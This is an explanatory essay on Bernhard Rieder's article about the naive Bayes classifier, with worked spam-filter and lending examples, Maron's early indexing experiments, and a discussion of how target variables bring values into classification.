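# Bernhard Rieder on the Bayes Classifier as an "Interested Reading of Reality"

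## What is Rieder's article about, and why does it study a technique?

A Bayes classifier is a method for sorting items into categories by estimating, from examples, how probable each category is for a given item. In a spam filter, the familiar use, someone marks old messages as spam or legitimate, and a program counts how often each word occurs in each group. When a new message arrives, the program uses its words to estimate which group it more probably belongs to. In machine learning, the marks are called *labels*. A label is the category that a person or a recorded event attaches to an example. A *feature* is any recorded property of an item, here the occurrence of a word. *Training* derives a decision model from the labelled examples, and a *classifier* is a procedure that assigns new items to categories, in this case by applying such a model.

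Bernhard Rieder's *Scrutinizing an algorithmic technique* (2017), an article in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*, is about the Bayes classifier. Rieder argues that the classifier subjects data to an "interested reading", in which every variable acquires a meaning in relation to a practical goal. In a spam filter, for example, the word "lottery" counts only as evidence for or against spam. He also argues that scholars in the humanities and social sciences should study techniques of this kind, because these techniques contain the central technical principles behind working software yet can generally be described in accessible language.

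Rieder has spent much of his career making software as well as writing about it. His University of Amsterdam staff page, *Dr. B. (Bernhard) Rieder*, lists him as Associate Professor of New Media and Digital Culture. He studied communication, history and philosophy in Vienna and took his doctorate at Paris 8 University in 2006. He wrote Netvizz, a tool that extracted data from Facebook for researchers, and with Erik Borra he released an open-source toolset for collecting and analysing Twitter data. In *Engines of Order* (2020), his later book on the subject, Rieder recalls that he began programming in high school, had little formal training, worked as a web developer and taught programming for about a decade. He first encountered information retrieval, the technical field concerned with finding items in large collections, during his doctorate. He was comfortable writing code but had not known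 how much he was missing, and the discovery "came as a shock". His article likewise distinguishes fluency in code from knowledge of the methods that people express in code.

The book's sixth chapter is a "heavily reworked and extended" version of the article, so the two texts are not interchangeable. (The book's note places the article in volume 30 of the journal, but it is in volume 20.) The chapter discusses, for example, an interview that Mark Zuckerberg gave in 2018, a year after the article came out. The book also draws heavily on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wanted a science of how machines function, not only of their uses and effects.

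### Secret code and general theory

The article starts from a difficulty in studying software, which is that companies keep much of it secret. In the book, Rieder accepts that outsiders may be unable to learn how Google's search ranking actually works, for practical, commercial and legal reasons, and that they may never see the specifications of the machine learning that filters Facebook's News Feed. But the engineers at these companies did not invent everything they use. They draw on scholarly papers, free software libraries and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, all of which anybody can read. Outsiders can study PageRank, Google's most famous algorithm, even though the company's current ranking is closed to them. A newcomer can install a free machine-learning library and train a first classifier in little more than an hour.

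This works only to the extent that companies build from public materials, because a method that a firm invents and keeps to itself is as inaccessible to outsiders as its code. Rieder acknowledges that many companies reserve some of their own techniques for internal use, and that patents and copyright restrict others.

Theories about computing in general are at the opposite extreme from the secret program. One of Rieder's examples is the critic David Golumbia, who argued in 2009 that computing carries a rationalist ideology, and that logical rules leave no room for real ambiguity because a proposition either follows or does not. Rieder replies that this is true of the logic gates in a processor but not of much of the software built on them. Programmers have long written software that handles partial truth, tentative conclusions and degrees of membership in a class. The Bayes classifier, for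 example, runs on binary hardware but outputs a probability, so a theory of software based on the hardware would get it wrong. Rieder rightly does not think this refutes Golumbia's wider point about the ideological role that computer enthusiasts have played.

Scholars in critical code studies propose reading the code itself where it is available, explicating programs roughly as a critic explicates a poem. Rieder doubts that most humanities scholars can learn to read any but trivial code in context. He offers no evidence for this, and their training could change. His better reason for not simply reading the code is that, in the field he studies, understanding the instructions is often not the hard part. He calls this field information ordering, which covers searching, ranking, filtering, classifying and recommending by computer. Someone who doesn't know probability theory can follow a classifier's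 code line by line and still not know why it multiplies the numbers it does.

### What counts as a technique

Rieder places the *algorithmic technique*, a reusable principle or method for making software, between the individual program and software in general. *Scrutinizing an algorithmic technique* presents such techniques as units of knowledge and expertise among people who make software. The third chapter of the book develops the idea at length through some related terms.

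An algorithm is a finite sequence of well-defined steps for solving a certain type of problem. Rieder borrows an example from Donald Knuth, who wrote the standard multi-volume work on the analysis of algorithms. The example is Euclid's procedure for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The procedure divides the first number by the second. If the remainder is zero, the second number is the answer. Otherwise, the second number replaces the first, the remainder replaces the second, and the procedure repeats. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Knuth sets this out in three steps of English and notation. Rieder turns the same algorithm into a program, with about a dozen lines of JavaScript that will run in a web browser.

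A technique is more general than either. Rieder's model is Knuth's treatment of sorting, which separates the broad approaches to putting a list in order before giving any particular algorithm. One approach is to take the items singly and insert each in its proper place among those already in order, as many bridge players do with their cards. Another is to swap pairs that are out of order until none are left. A third is to pick out the smallest item, then the next smallest, and so on. A fourth is to compare each item with all the others and count how many it exceeds. Each approach leads to several algorithms. Quicksort, which Tony Hoare devised in 1959, is one of four that Knuth lists under swapping. Rieder calls these broad approaches algorithmic techniques.

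Spam filtering has the same layers. The hunch that one can recognise spam by its wording has nothing to do with computers. Paul Graham made this hunch computable in 2002 when he proposed treating every word of a message as a statistical indicator of spam, and by then there were well-documented techniques for statistical classification to draw on. A filter written along these lines is a program, and a mail service that runs it, with its buttons for reporting junk, its other rules and its commercial aims, is a whole system.

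Rieder defines a technique only loosely. In the book he applies the term to recursion (a routine that calls itself), to ways of sorting a list, and to convolutional neural networks, a large family of methods for recognising objects in images. These differ enormously in scale, and he gives no rule for when a variation counts as a new technique. He says he cares more about how methods spread among programmers than about drawing such lines. The vagueness matters little for the Bayes classifier, because programmers would agree on its outline.

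### What a technique leaves undecided

In the sixth chapter, Rieder describes the classifier in plain English with a few simple formulas and then remarks that any software developer could build a working program from his description, and that every such program would be different. The description leaves a good deal to the person who carries it out:

- whether to reduce words to their stems, so that "winning" and "wins" count as one feature;
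- where to cut off very common and very rare words;
- how to calculate how specific a word is to a category;
- how to calculate the closeness between a new item and each category;
- whether the number of times people have used a document should affect its score;
- how to fit all of this into an interface and into the way people work.

The effects of these decisions are hard to predict, since a working classifier may handle a very large number of items and features. The fifth decision is an example. M. E. Maron, the physicist turned philosopher whose work on classifying documents Rieder follows, had built usage figures into an earlier method for ranking search results. This may well have made the results more useful, but it also moves frequently opened documents up the list, where more people will open them. The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of cumulative advantage the Matthew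 effect. It comes from one design decision, not from the general idea of ranking documents by probability, so someone who knew only the general technique couldn't tell whether a particular search engine had it.

Rieder himself says that the study of techniques is "not enough to make sense of actual systems". Elsewhere in the book he adds that one cannot deduce a program's effects in the world from the techniques that went into it. Studying techniques does give an investigator headings under which to compare systems, such as the units and features they work with, how training and feedback are set up, and how they arrive at decisions. For example, if a lender uses a classifier to decide on loans, an investigator who understands the technique will know to ask whose repayments and defaults served as labels, and over what period, but will have to find the answer in the lender's records.

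Studying a technique limits what the article can claim about power, because many of the questions people ask about algorithms concern particular systems, such as why one selected this applicant or showed this post. Rieder's method can show what a certain kind of system is able to do, but not what a particular system did on a given day.

### The course of the argument and its setting

*Scrutinizing an algorithmic technique* begins with the concept and then turns to the long history of formal or "mechanical" reasoning in commerce and government. Reasoning is mechanical when it proceeds by fixed rules that a person or a machine can follow without grasping what lies behind them. In the book, Rieder cites the German scholars Sybille Krämer and Horst Bredekamp, who point out that one can calculate correctly without being able to say what a zero is. After this history, the article comes to Maron's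 papers of the early 1960s, which Rieder uses to explain the classifier. It then takes up the question of power and ends by returning to the case for studying techniques. The order matters to the argument because it presents the classifier as a late addition to a practice of administering by calculation that is much older than the computer.

Any recent textbook explains the method, but Rieder goes back to Maron for a practical reason. Nobody was obliged to accept the early authors' proposals, so they had to explain and justify them in terms that current technical publications leave out. Once the method is in a software library, programmers can use it without knowing how it works. Similarly, those who call the standard sorting function of the web language PHP are mostly running Hoare's Quicksort, whether or not they have heard of it. Rieder discusses this persistence in *The historical trajectories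 of algorithmic techniques* (Stevenson, Helmond and Rieder, 2020), an interview about the book, and describes software-making as "constantly faced with the 'legacies' of previous work".

Rieder explains that he chose this classifier because readers can follow it without much mathematics and because it still shares traits with machine learning at large. It deals in probabilities, adjusts as new labelled examples arrive, and adapts easily to a single user. He calls it a surprisingly representative illustration of methods that learn from labelled data, though he notes that later methods, including deep neural networks, model complicated relations between features that Maron's simpler version ignores.

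The article appeared in a special issue on the social power of algorithms. In his introduction, *The Social Power of Algorithms*, the editor, Beer (2017), complains that social scientists and coders work in different registers and that few people are comfortable in both. He presents Rieder's "middle ground" between conceptual theories and technical details as a potentially rich place to work. He also calls the article a "significant intervention" in the understanding of classification, though this praise counts for little because editors speak well of the articles they have chosen. He takes from it the point that algorithmic techniques build on existing categories and ideas, and lists it among the contributions that discuss filter bubbles, the worry that systems which sort by past patterns will keep showing people more of the same.

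In the same introduction, Beer warns that it is probably a mistake to detach an algorithm from the social world and examine it as a self-contained object, since people design algorithms with outcomes in mind and then rework them in light of the results. This seems to count against studying a technique apart from the systems that use it. Rieder holds in the book that one can isolate a technique's working principles for study while accepting that every actual use is part of a larger system and a local setting. The separation is easy for sorting by exchange, because the procedure is the same whatever the list is for, but it is harder for a Bayes classifier, which nobody can train until someone has decided what the categories are.

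## How does a Bayes classifier work, and what did Maron's experiment show?

Bayes's theorem is a rule for calculating how probable a hypothesis is, given a piece of evidence. In the sixth chapter of *Engines of Order*, Rieder illustrates it with a long-haired person seen only from behind. In the example, half the population are women, and 75% of women and 15% of men have long hair. A town of 1,000 people would then have 375 long-haired women and 75 long-haired men, so the probability that this person is a woman is 375/450, or about 0.833.

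In symbols, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(woman | long hair) = P(long hair | woman) × P(woman) / P(long hair)

P(woman) is the *prior probability*, which is how probable the category is before considering hair length. The left-hand side is the *posterior probability*, which takes hair length into account. The prior can matter as much as the evidence. At a firm where only one employee in ten is a woman, the same rates of long hair among women and men give 75 long-haired women and 135 long-haired men per thousand employees, and the probability that a long-haired employee is a woman drops to 0.36. Rieder adds that even this example depends on a questionable division of people into two groups, and on prior knowledge that someone had to construct.

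### From one clue to many

A spam filter has to weigh the evidence of many words together, but it will hardly ever find old messages with exactly the same combination of words to check how many were spam. Thirty words, each present or absent, can combine in more than a billion ways. *Bayes and Naive-Bayes Classifier* (Vijaykumar, Vikramkumar and Trilochan, 2014) gives the number of separate probabilities a program would have to estimate for two categories as 2(2ⁿ − 1), where n is the number of features. For 30 features that is about 2.1 billion (the paper's figure of more than 3 billion is a slip), and the program would need to see each combination several times.

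The *naive* Bayes classifier avoids this by assuming that features are independent within each category. Once we know that a message is spam, on this assumption, finding the word "free" in it tells us nothing about whether it also contains "invoice". The probability of a combination is then just the product of the separate probabilities, and 30 features need only 60 of them. Each category gets a score:

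score(category) = P(category) × P(feature 1 | category) × P(feature 2 | category) × …

The classifier picks the category with the highest score. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior probabilities.

Suppose a user has labelled ten messages, four as spam and six as legitimate, and two words occur in them as follows.

| Word | Spam messages with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam rate ÷ legitimate rate |
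|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | 1 of 4 (0.25) | 4 of 6 (0.667) | 0.375 |
| free | 3 of 4 (0.75) | 1 of 6 (0.167) | 4.5 |

A new message contains both words. Its score for spam is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.075, and its score for legitimate mail is 0.6 × 0.667 × 0.167 = 0.067. The probability of spam is therefore 0.075 / 0.142, or about 0.53. The calculation is easier to follow as odds. The prior odds of spam are 4 to 6, "invoice" multiplies them by 0.375 and "free" by 4.5, and (4/6) × 0.375 × 4.5 = 1.125. Odds of 1.125 to 1 equal a probability of about 0.53, so the filter only just classifies the message as spam.

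The filter learns only by recounting its examples. If the user now moves the message back to the inbox, the filter has eleven examples, seven of them legitimate. "Invoice" then occurs in five of the seven and "free" in two. For another message with the same two words, the odds of spam fall to 0.525 and the probability to 0.34.

The calculation scored only the words that were present. In *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*, McCallum and Nigam distinguish a version of the method that records whether each word occurs from one that counts how often it occurs. The first version also treats a missing word as evidence. If the program ignores missing words, a message that contains "free" but not "invoice" has odds of 3 to 1 of being spam. Three of the four spam messages lack "invoice", compared with two of the six legitimate ones, so including its absence raises the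 odds to 6.75 to 1.

Rieder describes the classifier as adding up the clues, whereas the formula multiplies them. Both descriptions are correct if the numbers added are logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. In the example, the natural logarithms of 4/6, 0.375 and 4.5 are −0.405, −0.981 and 1.504. They add up to 0.118, which is the logarithm of 1.125. Programmers usually prefer the sum because ordinary computer arithmetic can round the product to zero. This happens, for example, if a message has 200 words, each with a probability of one in a hundred, since the product is then a decimal point followed by 399 zeros and a 1.

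A different zero causes more trouble. Suppose "prize" occurs in two of the four spam messages and in none of the legitimate ones. The estimated probability of "prize" in legitimate mail is then 0, which makes the whole product zero for any message containing the word. The classifier therefore classifies that message as spam with certainty, even if every other word suggests it is legitimate. Six messages are too few to show that legitimate mail never mentions prizes.

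The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which means adding a small amount to every count. In the simplest form, the program acts as if each category had two extra messages, one with the word and one without. "Prize" then has a probability of 3/6 in spam and 1/8 in legitimate mail, which makes it strong evidence of spam but no longer conclusive. Smoothing also changes "invoice" to 2/6 against 5/8, and "free" to 4/6 against 2/8. The odds that the message with both words is spam are now 0.95, a probability of 0.49, so the filter lets it through. With thousands of labelled messages, smoothing would make little difference for common words, but most words are rare. Smoothing is thus another decision left to the programmer that can change the result.

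### Maron and Kuhns: people supply the weights

In the late 1950s, M. E. Maron worked at Ramo-Wooldridge, a Californian technology company, and was dissatisfied with how libraries indexed documents for machine searching. An indexer either assigned a term to a document or did not, and a search returned every document with matching terms, in no particular order. Maron explained in *An Historical Note on the Origins of Probabilistic Indexing* (2008) that he wanted to replace this two-valued thinking with probabilities.

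*Probabilistic Indexing*, an internal report by Maron, Kuhns and Ray (1959), compared a library to a noisy communication line. The documents are the messages sent, the indexer is the noisy line, and the index terms are the messages received. A good receiver works out which message was most probably sent, given what arrived, and a good search system should likewise work out which document is most probably relevant, given the terms in a request. The report uses Bayes's theorem to do this. For a request of one term, it reduces the calculation to ranking documents by the term's weight multiplied by how often readers use the document.

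An indexer sets the weight by judging how strongly the term applies to the document. Suppose a reader asks for "hydraulics". One document has a weight of 0.7 for that term and accounts for 1% of the library's use, and another has a weight of 0.3 and accounts for 3%. Multiplying each weight by the share of use gives 0.007 and 0.009, so the second document ranks first although it is less about hydraulics.

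Maron and his colleagues also explained why they did not ask indexers to estimate directly the probability that a document will satisfy a request. An indexer reads one document at a time and considers which terms might apply to it, so it is easier to judge which terms a reader would use to ask for that document. Similarly, we know how common long hair is among women and want to know how common women are among people with long hair.

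To test the idea, the three took 110 short articles on the physical sciences from the magazine *Science News Letter*. They picked out 577 keywords, grouped them into 47 index terms, and gave each term that applied to an article a weight in eighths. A weight of 8/8 meant that the term was highly specific and covered a whole major subject of the article, and 1/8 meant that the indexer would rather have left it out but thought some readers might want it. They concluded that the computed numbers measured probable relevance. However, the library was tiny and had no history of readers, so they had to make up the usage figures. The test therefore could not show whether real usage figures improve a search.

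Maron and Kuhns presented the method to a wider public in *On Relevance, Probabilistic Indexing and Information Retrieval* (1960). They called the computed figure the "relevance number" and described search results as a list in order of probable relevance, which is how search engines still present them. Rieder disagrees with writers on text classification who sometimes name this article as one of the first accounts of a naive Bayes classifier. He seems right, because the method ranks documents for a request and doesn't learn from examples, since people supply every weight by hand.

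Rieder's summary of the method is looser than the original in how it handles requests with several terms. He multiplies each term's weight in the request by its weight in the document and adds the products, which gives a score that is not strictly a probability. Maron and colleagues treated such requests as logical combinations and required the combined weights to obey the rules of probability. For a request of the form "A or B", they added the two weights and subtracted the weight for both together, so the total could not exceed 1. This difference does not affect Rieder's argument.

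### Maron's 1961 experiment

Maron next tried to do without the indexer, whom he considered slow, unreliable and biased. He had a first version of *Automatic Indexing* (Maron, 1961) by September 1960, two months after his article with Kuhns came out. His experiment used 405 abstracts of computing publications and 32 subject categories he had created for it. He set aside 145 abstracts as new documents and used the other 260 for training. People sorted the training abstracts into the categories, and this sorting replaced the indexers' weights.

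Maron then chose which words to count. He removed articles, prepositions and other common function words, then words that occurred fewer than three times, and then words such as "data" and "computer", which are very common in writing about computing. About 1,000 words remained. A computer counted how often each occurred in each category, and Maron went through the printed lists by hand, looking for words that peaked in a single category. He kept 90 of these as clue words. The program could now use the clue words in any abstract to calculate the probability that it belonged to each category.

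The program's first choice was correct for 84.6% of the 247 training abstracts that Maron scored. It did much worse on the 145 new ones. Twenty of these contained no clue word, and 40 contained only one. The program put 44 of the remaining 85 (51.8%) in the correct category. Accuracy rose with the number of clue words, from 48.7% for abstracts with one to 100% for those with six or more.

The 51.8% success rate is well above the roughly 3% expected from guessing blindly among 32 categories, but it leaves out 60 of the 145 new abstracts. Counting all of those as failures lowers the rate to 30%. That is probably too low, since the program might have placed some of the 40 single-clue abstracts correctly, but a library that wanted to replace its indexers would have had to handle all 145. "Correct" also meant only that the program agreed with a human sorter, although Maron wanted to automate the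 work because human indexers were unreliable.

Part of the drop from 84.6% to 51.8% is to be expected when a program sorts documents it was not trained on, but Maron's way of choosing words made it larger. He had only 260 training abstracts for 32 categories, about eight per category, so a word could peak in one category by chance. Borko and Bernick, two researchers at the System Development Corporation, later tested this on the same 405 abstracts, which people had re-sorted into 21 categories. With Maron's 90 words, his formula matched the human sorting for 79.6% of the training abstracts and 45.5% of the new ones. With 90 words that Borko and Bernick had chosen by frequency, it matched only 62.7% of the training abstracts but 58% of the new ones.

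Maron's experiment showed that a program could sort documents far better than chance by counting words in examples that people had sorted, with no information about what the words mean. It did not show that Bayes's theorem was the best tool for the job. Borko and Bernick also tried factor analysis, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur together, on the same material, and it did about as well as Maron's formula.

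This had little immediate effect on practice. According to Sebastiani (2001), the most popular way to classify text in working systems until the late 1980s was with rules that experts wrote by hand, and machine learning displaced this approach only during the 1990s. Even then, people could use the method without having heard of Maron. In *bayesian reference* (2004), a message to the mailing list of the spam filter SpamBayes, the developer Anthony Baxter passed on an early reference that somebody had sent him, to Maron's 1961 article, which he had not been able to find online.

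### Why a false assumption often does little harm

Words are not independent, even within a category. An email that contains "Hong" will almost certainly contain "Kong", and spam that offers pills is more likely than other spam to mention a pharmacy. A naive Bayes classifier treats such words as separate pieces of evidence, so it counts the same evidence more than once.

Suppose that in the ten-message example, "offer" occurs in exactly the same messages as "free". Finding "offer" in a message that contains "free" then adds no information, but the classifier still multiplies the odds by 4.5 a second time. This raises the odds from 1.125 to about 5.1 and the probability of spam from 0.53 to 0.84. The new probability is much too high, but the filter puts the message in the same category as before.

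The method often works mainly because the program only needs to give the right category the highest score, by any margin. Counting the same evidence twice is therefore usually harmless when most of the words favor the same category, but it can cause errors when the evidence is finely balanced. If "attached" occurs in exactly the same messages as "invoice", the classifier counts the evidence for legitimate mail twice. The odds of spam fall from 1.125 to 0.42, and a message that the filter would otherwise have marked as spam goes to the inbox.

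In a 1997 article that Rieder quotes, Pedro Domingos and Michael Pazzani reported that the simple Bayesian classifier did better than several more sophisticated methods on a large number of data sets, for reasons that were "not clearly understood". Rieder finds it striking that researchers could be puzzled by a method when they had all the data and the full source code. His explanation is that nobody knows beforehand what statistical relationships a large data set contains, and that they can only be found by using more statistics. Researchers therefore study classifiers rather as biologists study animals, by trying to find out which kinds of data each one does well on.

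The category that a naive Bayes classifier picks is therefore more trustworthy than the probability it gives. A probability of 0.99 does not mean that 99 out of 100 such messages are spam. This is awkward for Rieder, who values the classifier as an example partly because it gives degrees of certainty rather than a yes or no. When features overlap, as words do, those degrees are usually too extreme. Rieder also writes that the Bayesian outlook encourages people to seek as much evidence as possible, so a spam filter might look at a message's images, formatting, sender and time of day as well as its words. Each new feature requires only one more probability per category, but if the new features overlap with the old ones, they add more false confidence than information.

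Programmers can reduce the problem by using pairs of neighbouring words as features, so that "Hong Kong" counts as one piece of evidence, though they then have to remove the single words so the program doesn't count them again. Bayesian networks represent some of the dependencies between features explicitly, but they need much more computation. Maron had good reason not to attempt this in 1961, given the computers of the time and the few abstracts he had to count.

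### Using Bayes's theorem without being a Bayesian

"Bayes" also names one side of an old dispute about what probability is. *Frequentists* define a probability as how often something happens in a long run of cases, while *Bayesians* define it as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a single case and should revise as evidence comes in. Both accept Bayes's theorem, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. They disagree about when it can be applied, especially about whether it makes sense to give a prior probability to something that is not the outcome of a repeatable process.

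The ten-message example doesn't depend on a Bayesian view of probability. The prior was the share of spam among old messages, and the other probabilities were also shares that anybody could check by counting. Rieder cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard artificial intelligence textbook for the view that a naive Bayes model need not be Bayesian. To a Bayesian, smoothing by adding one message with the word and one without expresses a prior belief that every possible frequency of the word is equally likely. A programmer may add them simply because the filter then makes fewer mistakes.

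Maron and his colleagues mostly treated probabilities as frequencies. The prior in their 1959 report was a record of how often readers used each document. They explained an indexer's weight as an estimate of how many readers would have used the term to request the document, which one could in principle measure by showing the document to a sample of readers and asking them. But they did not think the system depended on any interpretation of probability, since "success is the only criterion upon which a retrieval system should be judged". Rieder finds the same attitude among later computer scientists, who rarely ask whether a technique is frequentist or Bayesian once it performs well.

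## In what sense is the classifier's reading "interested"?

The naive Bayes formula does not determine which categories to use. Someone has to decide what to tell apart, such as spam and legitimate mail, and Rieder's argument begins with that decision. The labels then fix which answers count as correct, training gives each feature a weight based on those labels, and a mail service or a lender acts on the result, for example by hiding a message or refusing a loan. None of these steps requires a theory of what the words mean or what the borrowers are like. Rieder calls the definition of the *target variable*, the outcome people build a classifier to predict, "the central locus of normativity", meaning the main place where values enter.

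For example, suppose the user now wants to pick out urgent mail and relabels the ten messages from the spam example, five as urgent and five as not urgent. "Invoice" occurs in four of the urgent messages and one of the others, and "free" occurs in one urgent message and three others. The prior odds are even, so the odds that a new message with both words is urgent are 1 × 4 × 0.333 = 1.333.

| | Goal: find spam | Goal: find urgent mail |
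|---|---|---|
| "invoice" multiplies the odds by | 0.375 | 4 |
| "free" multiplies the odds by | 4.5 | 0.333 |
| Probability for a message with both words | 0.53 | 0.57 |

"Invoice" counted against spam and now counts for urgency, while "free" counted for spam and now counts against urgency. The spam program would send the new message to the junk folder, and the urgency program would move it to the top of the inbox. The two programs use the same messages and formula and differ only in their labels.

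Rieder contrasts this with the common picture of an algorithm as a recipe, in which Facebook's developers decide how much each factor should count in the News Feed. In a Vienna lecture, *Against Ethics in Data Mining* (2018), he describes how developers have moved from asking what the formula should be, given their ideas about relevance, to training a model and asking which settings have tested best for a goal such as more user interaction. Anyone who wants to dispute the developers' values should therefore look at the goal before the weights.

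Rieder was already arguing in a 2014 keynote that these systems give every signal a value in pursuit of operational goals, according to the blog report *Entering the Age of the Generative Algorithm*. By 2016 he was calling such practices "interested readings of reality". A footnote in his book credits David Berry with having described network models as particular "readings of reality" in 2008, so Rieder's own addition is the word "interested".

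### Why "interested" does not mean "biased"

Rieder calls the classifier's reading "interested" because people design the whole process around an openly stated goal. They can do this without getting any facts wrong, so he isn't using the word in the sense of an interested party, whom we naturally suspect of distorting the facts because they have a stake in the outcome.

Rieder's example is a payday lender, a company offering small, short-term, high-cost loans, that uses Facebook data to judge applicants. He refers to Deville's *Leaky data* (2013), an article about the British lender Wonga. Past customers have in effect labelled their own profiles by repaying or defaulting, so the lender doesn't need a sociologist to work out which tastes go with which social class. Training turns every item in a profile into a sign of creditworthiness or its opposite. According to the IMF's *"Datafied" lending*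 (2021), people who use Apple's iOS devices are more likely to repay, as are people who spend longer scrolling through a lender's terms and conditions. Many of these features stand in for income and similar things.

Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 past customers defaulted, and that 30 of the defaulters and 450 of the others had iPhones. The default rate is then 30/480, or 6.3%, among iPhone owners and 70/520, or 13.5%, among everyone else. If the lender charges people without iPhones more, it is reading the figures correctly. The labels record real events, and the pattern may well hold for next year's customers. But 450 of the 520 people without iPhones repaid their loans, and people with less money will tend to pay more for credit.

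Rieder has this kind of case in mind in *Big Data and the Paradox of Diversity* (2016), where he sets aside skewed data, false positives and other errors to criticise "data mining that works". He argues that it makes the differences within an unequal society available for profitable decisions and installs an "economic morality" as the guiding principle. In the Vienna lecture, he explains that this means judging people by their economic usefulness, so that economic vulnerability becomes a liability. He allows that more data might reduce discrimination against groups, but removing bias would not answer his criticism, since the result could be a "permanent and personalized meritocracy" in which anything a person does may affect their credit.

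The lender can reply that someone must bear the cost of defaults. If the lender ignored phones and charged all 1,000 customers the same, the iPhone owners would pay for some of the losses on the others. Whether that would be fairer depends on how one thinks a society should share such costs. Rieder's criticism depends on an answer to this question, which the classifier can't provide.

Rieder mostly leaves the separate problem of unfair labels to others. For the Bayes classifier, he refers in a footnote to a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Calders and Verwer. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* deals with data from past decisions that discriminated, for instance by gender or race. Suppose an employer had 100 male and 100 female applicants, all equally qualified, and accepted 50 of the men and 30 of the women. A classifier trained on these decisions,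 with gender as its only feature, gives a man a 0.5 probability of acceptance and a woman 0.3. If the classifier uses more features, removing gender may not help, because others can carry the same information. A lender that ignores race but uses addresses has this problem wherever people of different races live in different districts.

Calders and Verwer require the classifier's decisions to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. In the example, it would have to accept men and women at the same rate. They propose three ways to change naive Bayes to achieve this:

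- adjust the probability of a positive decision for each group until the rates match;
- train a separate model for each group and then balance the two;
- assume that behind each recorded label there is an unrecorded fair one, and estimate it from the data.

Kamiran and Calders, who studied the same problem, warn that incorrect training data will produce poor models with any type of classifier. This warning applies to the employer, who presumably wants the best staff and whose old decisions undervalued the women who made up half the applicants. Correcting the labels would help both the women and the employer. The warning doesn't apply to the payday lender, whose labels are accurate and whose profits would probably fall if it had to treat both groups of phone owners alike. Bias is thus distinct from purpose, and even with corrected labels the employer's classifier would still judge every applicant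 by what the employer wants.

Someone also has to choose independence as a goal. Choosing it means treating the whole difference between two groups as discrimination, although part of it may have other causes. In one widely used census data set, women earn less than men on average but also work fewer hours a week, and people may disagree about whether the difference in hours is itself unfair. A company may also adopt independence for commercial reasons. Calders and Verwer warn that firms that naively apply machine learning could face "huge fines".

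### Accounting realism and revealed preference

Rieder borrows from Alain Desrosières, a French statistician and historian of statistics, to describe how people judge a classifier's results. In *How Real Are Statistics?* (2001), Desrosières distinguishes several attitudes to figures. *Metrological realism* treats the thing measured as existing independently of the measurement, like the height of a mountain, so the important questions are about precision and error. *Accounting realism* comes from business, where people keep accounts to make decisions. An accountant has to put some value on a loan the borrower may never repay. An optimistic value is partly a bet on the future, so it isn't a lie in the way a false cash balance would be.

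The two attitudes clashed in national statistical institutes in the 1950s and 1960s. Statisticians disliked the rough estimates that national accountants used for things like changes in inventories. The accountants answered that policymakers needed the figures, and that a poor estimate was better than none if it fitted into accounts that had to balance.

Most people take the accountants' attitude to a spam filter. They ask whether it saves them time without hiding mail they need, not whether 0.53 measures a real property of a message. Rieder quotes Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of information retrieval, who wrote that performance tests in artificial intelligence measure "acceptability not … truth".

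In the Vienna lecture, Rieder speaks of a shift from metrological to accounting realism. Desrosières gives little support for this, since he dates double-entry bookkeeping to well before the astronomers' theory of measurement error and finds the two attitudes closely intertwined in practice. A lender's classifier also combines them. It estimates default rates from many past cases, as a statistician would, and the lender judges the estimates by whether they make money. Desrosières also describes a third attitude, that of users who equate reality with the database and would rather not know how it was produced. This may best describe a programmer who downloads a labelled data set and starts training a model.

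Companies that train on their users' behaviour also need a reason to think that the result is good for the users. Rieder traces this reason to *revealed preference*, an idea from the economist Paul Samuelson. Dissatisfied with theories of utility that had become too complicated to measure, Samuelson proposed in 1938 to infer what people prefer from what they buy. On a website, every click can be treated as evidence of what the user prefers. If a music service recommends a song and the user plays it, the service has satisfied the user's revealed preference and also increased its own use. Rieder calls this logic circular. The company trains its system on clicks, shows people more of what gets clicks, and takes the new clicks as evidence that people wanted it.

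The inference is also weaker for clicks than it was for Samuelson's shoppers, who spent money they could have used for something else. A user gives up almost nothing by clicking, and can choose only among the items the system has displayed.

Companies can pick other targets. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that Facebook had asked panels of users to rank posts by how "meaningful" they were. He expected the company's new priorities to reduce the time people spent on the site, but assured shareholders that this would be good for business in the long run. Rieder imagines Facebook using the panels' rankings as labels for a classifier that it then applies to everyone. The technique would be the same as before with a different target variable, and Facebook alone would choose that variable and how to measure it.

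### Power and neutrality

Rieder takes his account of power from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who described power as a network of relations rather than something a ruler owns. On this view, people exercise power by "conducting conduct", which includes making some outcomes more or less likely. A classifier is well suited to this. When Facebook places one post at the top of a feed and leaves out another, it makes the user more likely to read the first, without giving orders or forbidding anything. Rieder compares this to walls rather than signs, since it changes what people can see and where they can go. Each decision may be trivial, but a large platform makes an enormous number of them.

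Rieder denies that the Bayes classifier is neutral, but he also denies that it has an intrinsic bias or an allegiance to a particular political model. He says it specifies neither its purpose nor what happens to its output. These claims can seem contradictory, because people who call a tool neutral usually mean that its users supply the purpose. A personal spam filter, for example, serves the person whose mail it sorts.

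Rieder answers that the technique gives its users a new ability, but not equally. Before such methods existed, no lender could check thousands of details about each applicant against the repayment records of past customers. Anyone can now train a classifier on their own email, but few organisations have the records to do it for loans or news. So a method that favours no purpose in itself can still shift power towards those who hold the data. This seems right, though it makes the politics depend on who owns the data in a given market, which we cannot learn by studying the technique.

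### How much does the goal decide?

Once someone has fixed a goal, the data still limit what a classifier can find, so the goal doesn't completely determine the reading. Maron's program, for example, misplaced nearly half of the new abstracts he scored. Similarly, if the user labels the ten messages by tossing a coin, some words will seem to predict the labels, but they will do no better than chance on new messages labeled the same way.

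Rieder can accept this, since his criticism is aimed at data mining that works. He calls the masses of data that companies collect "somewhat spotty and skewed windows on complex societies", which implies that the data show something real. The goal determines which patterns a program looks for, but not whether they are in the data. But the labels used to test a program on new examples usually come from the same source as the training labels, so a program that perfectly imitated the discriminating employer would get a perfect score. Loan defaults make a better test, because whether people repay is a matter of fact and not of the lender's opinion. Spärck Jones's contrast between acceptability and truth is too sharp here. Even so, there are no labels for the applicants the lender refused, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

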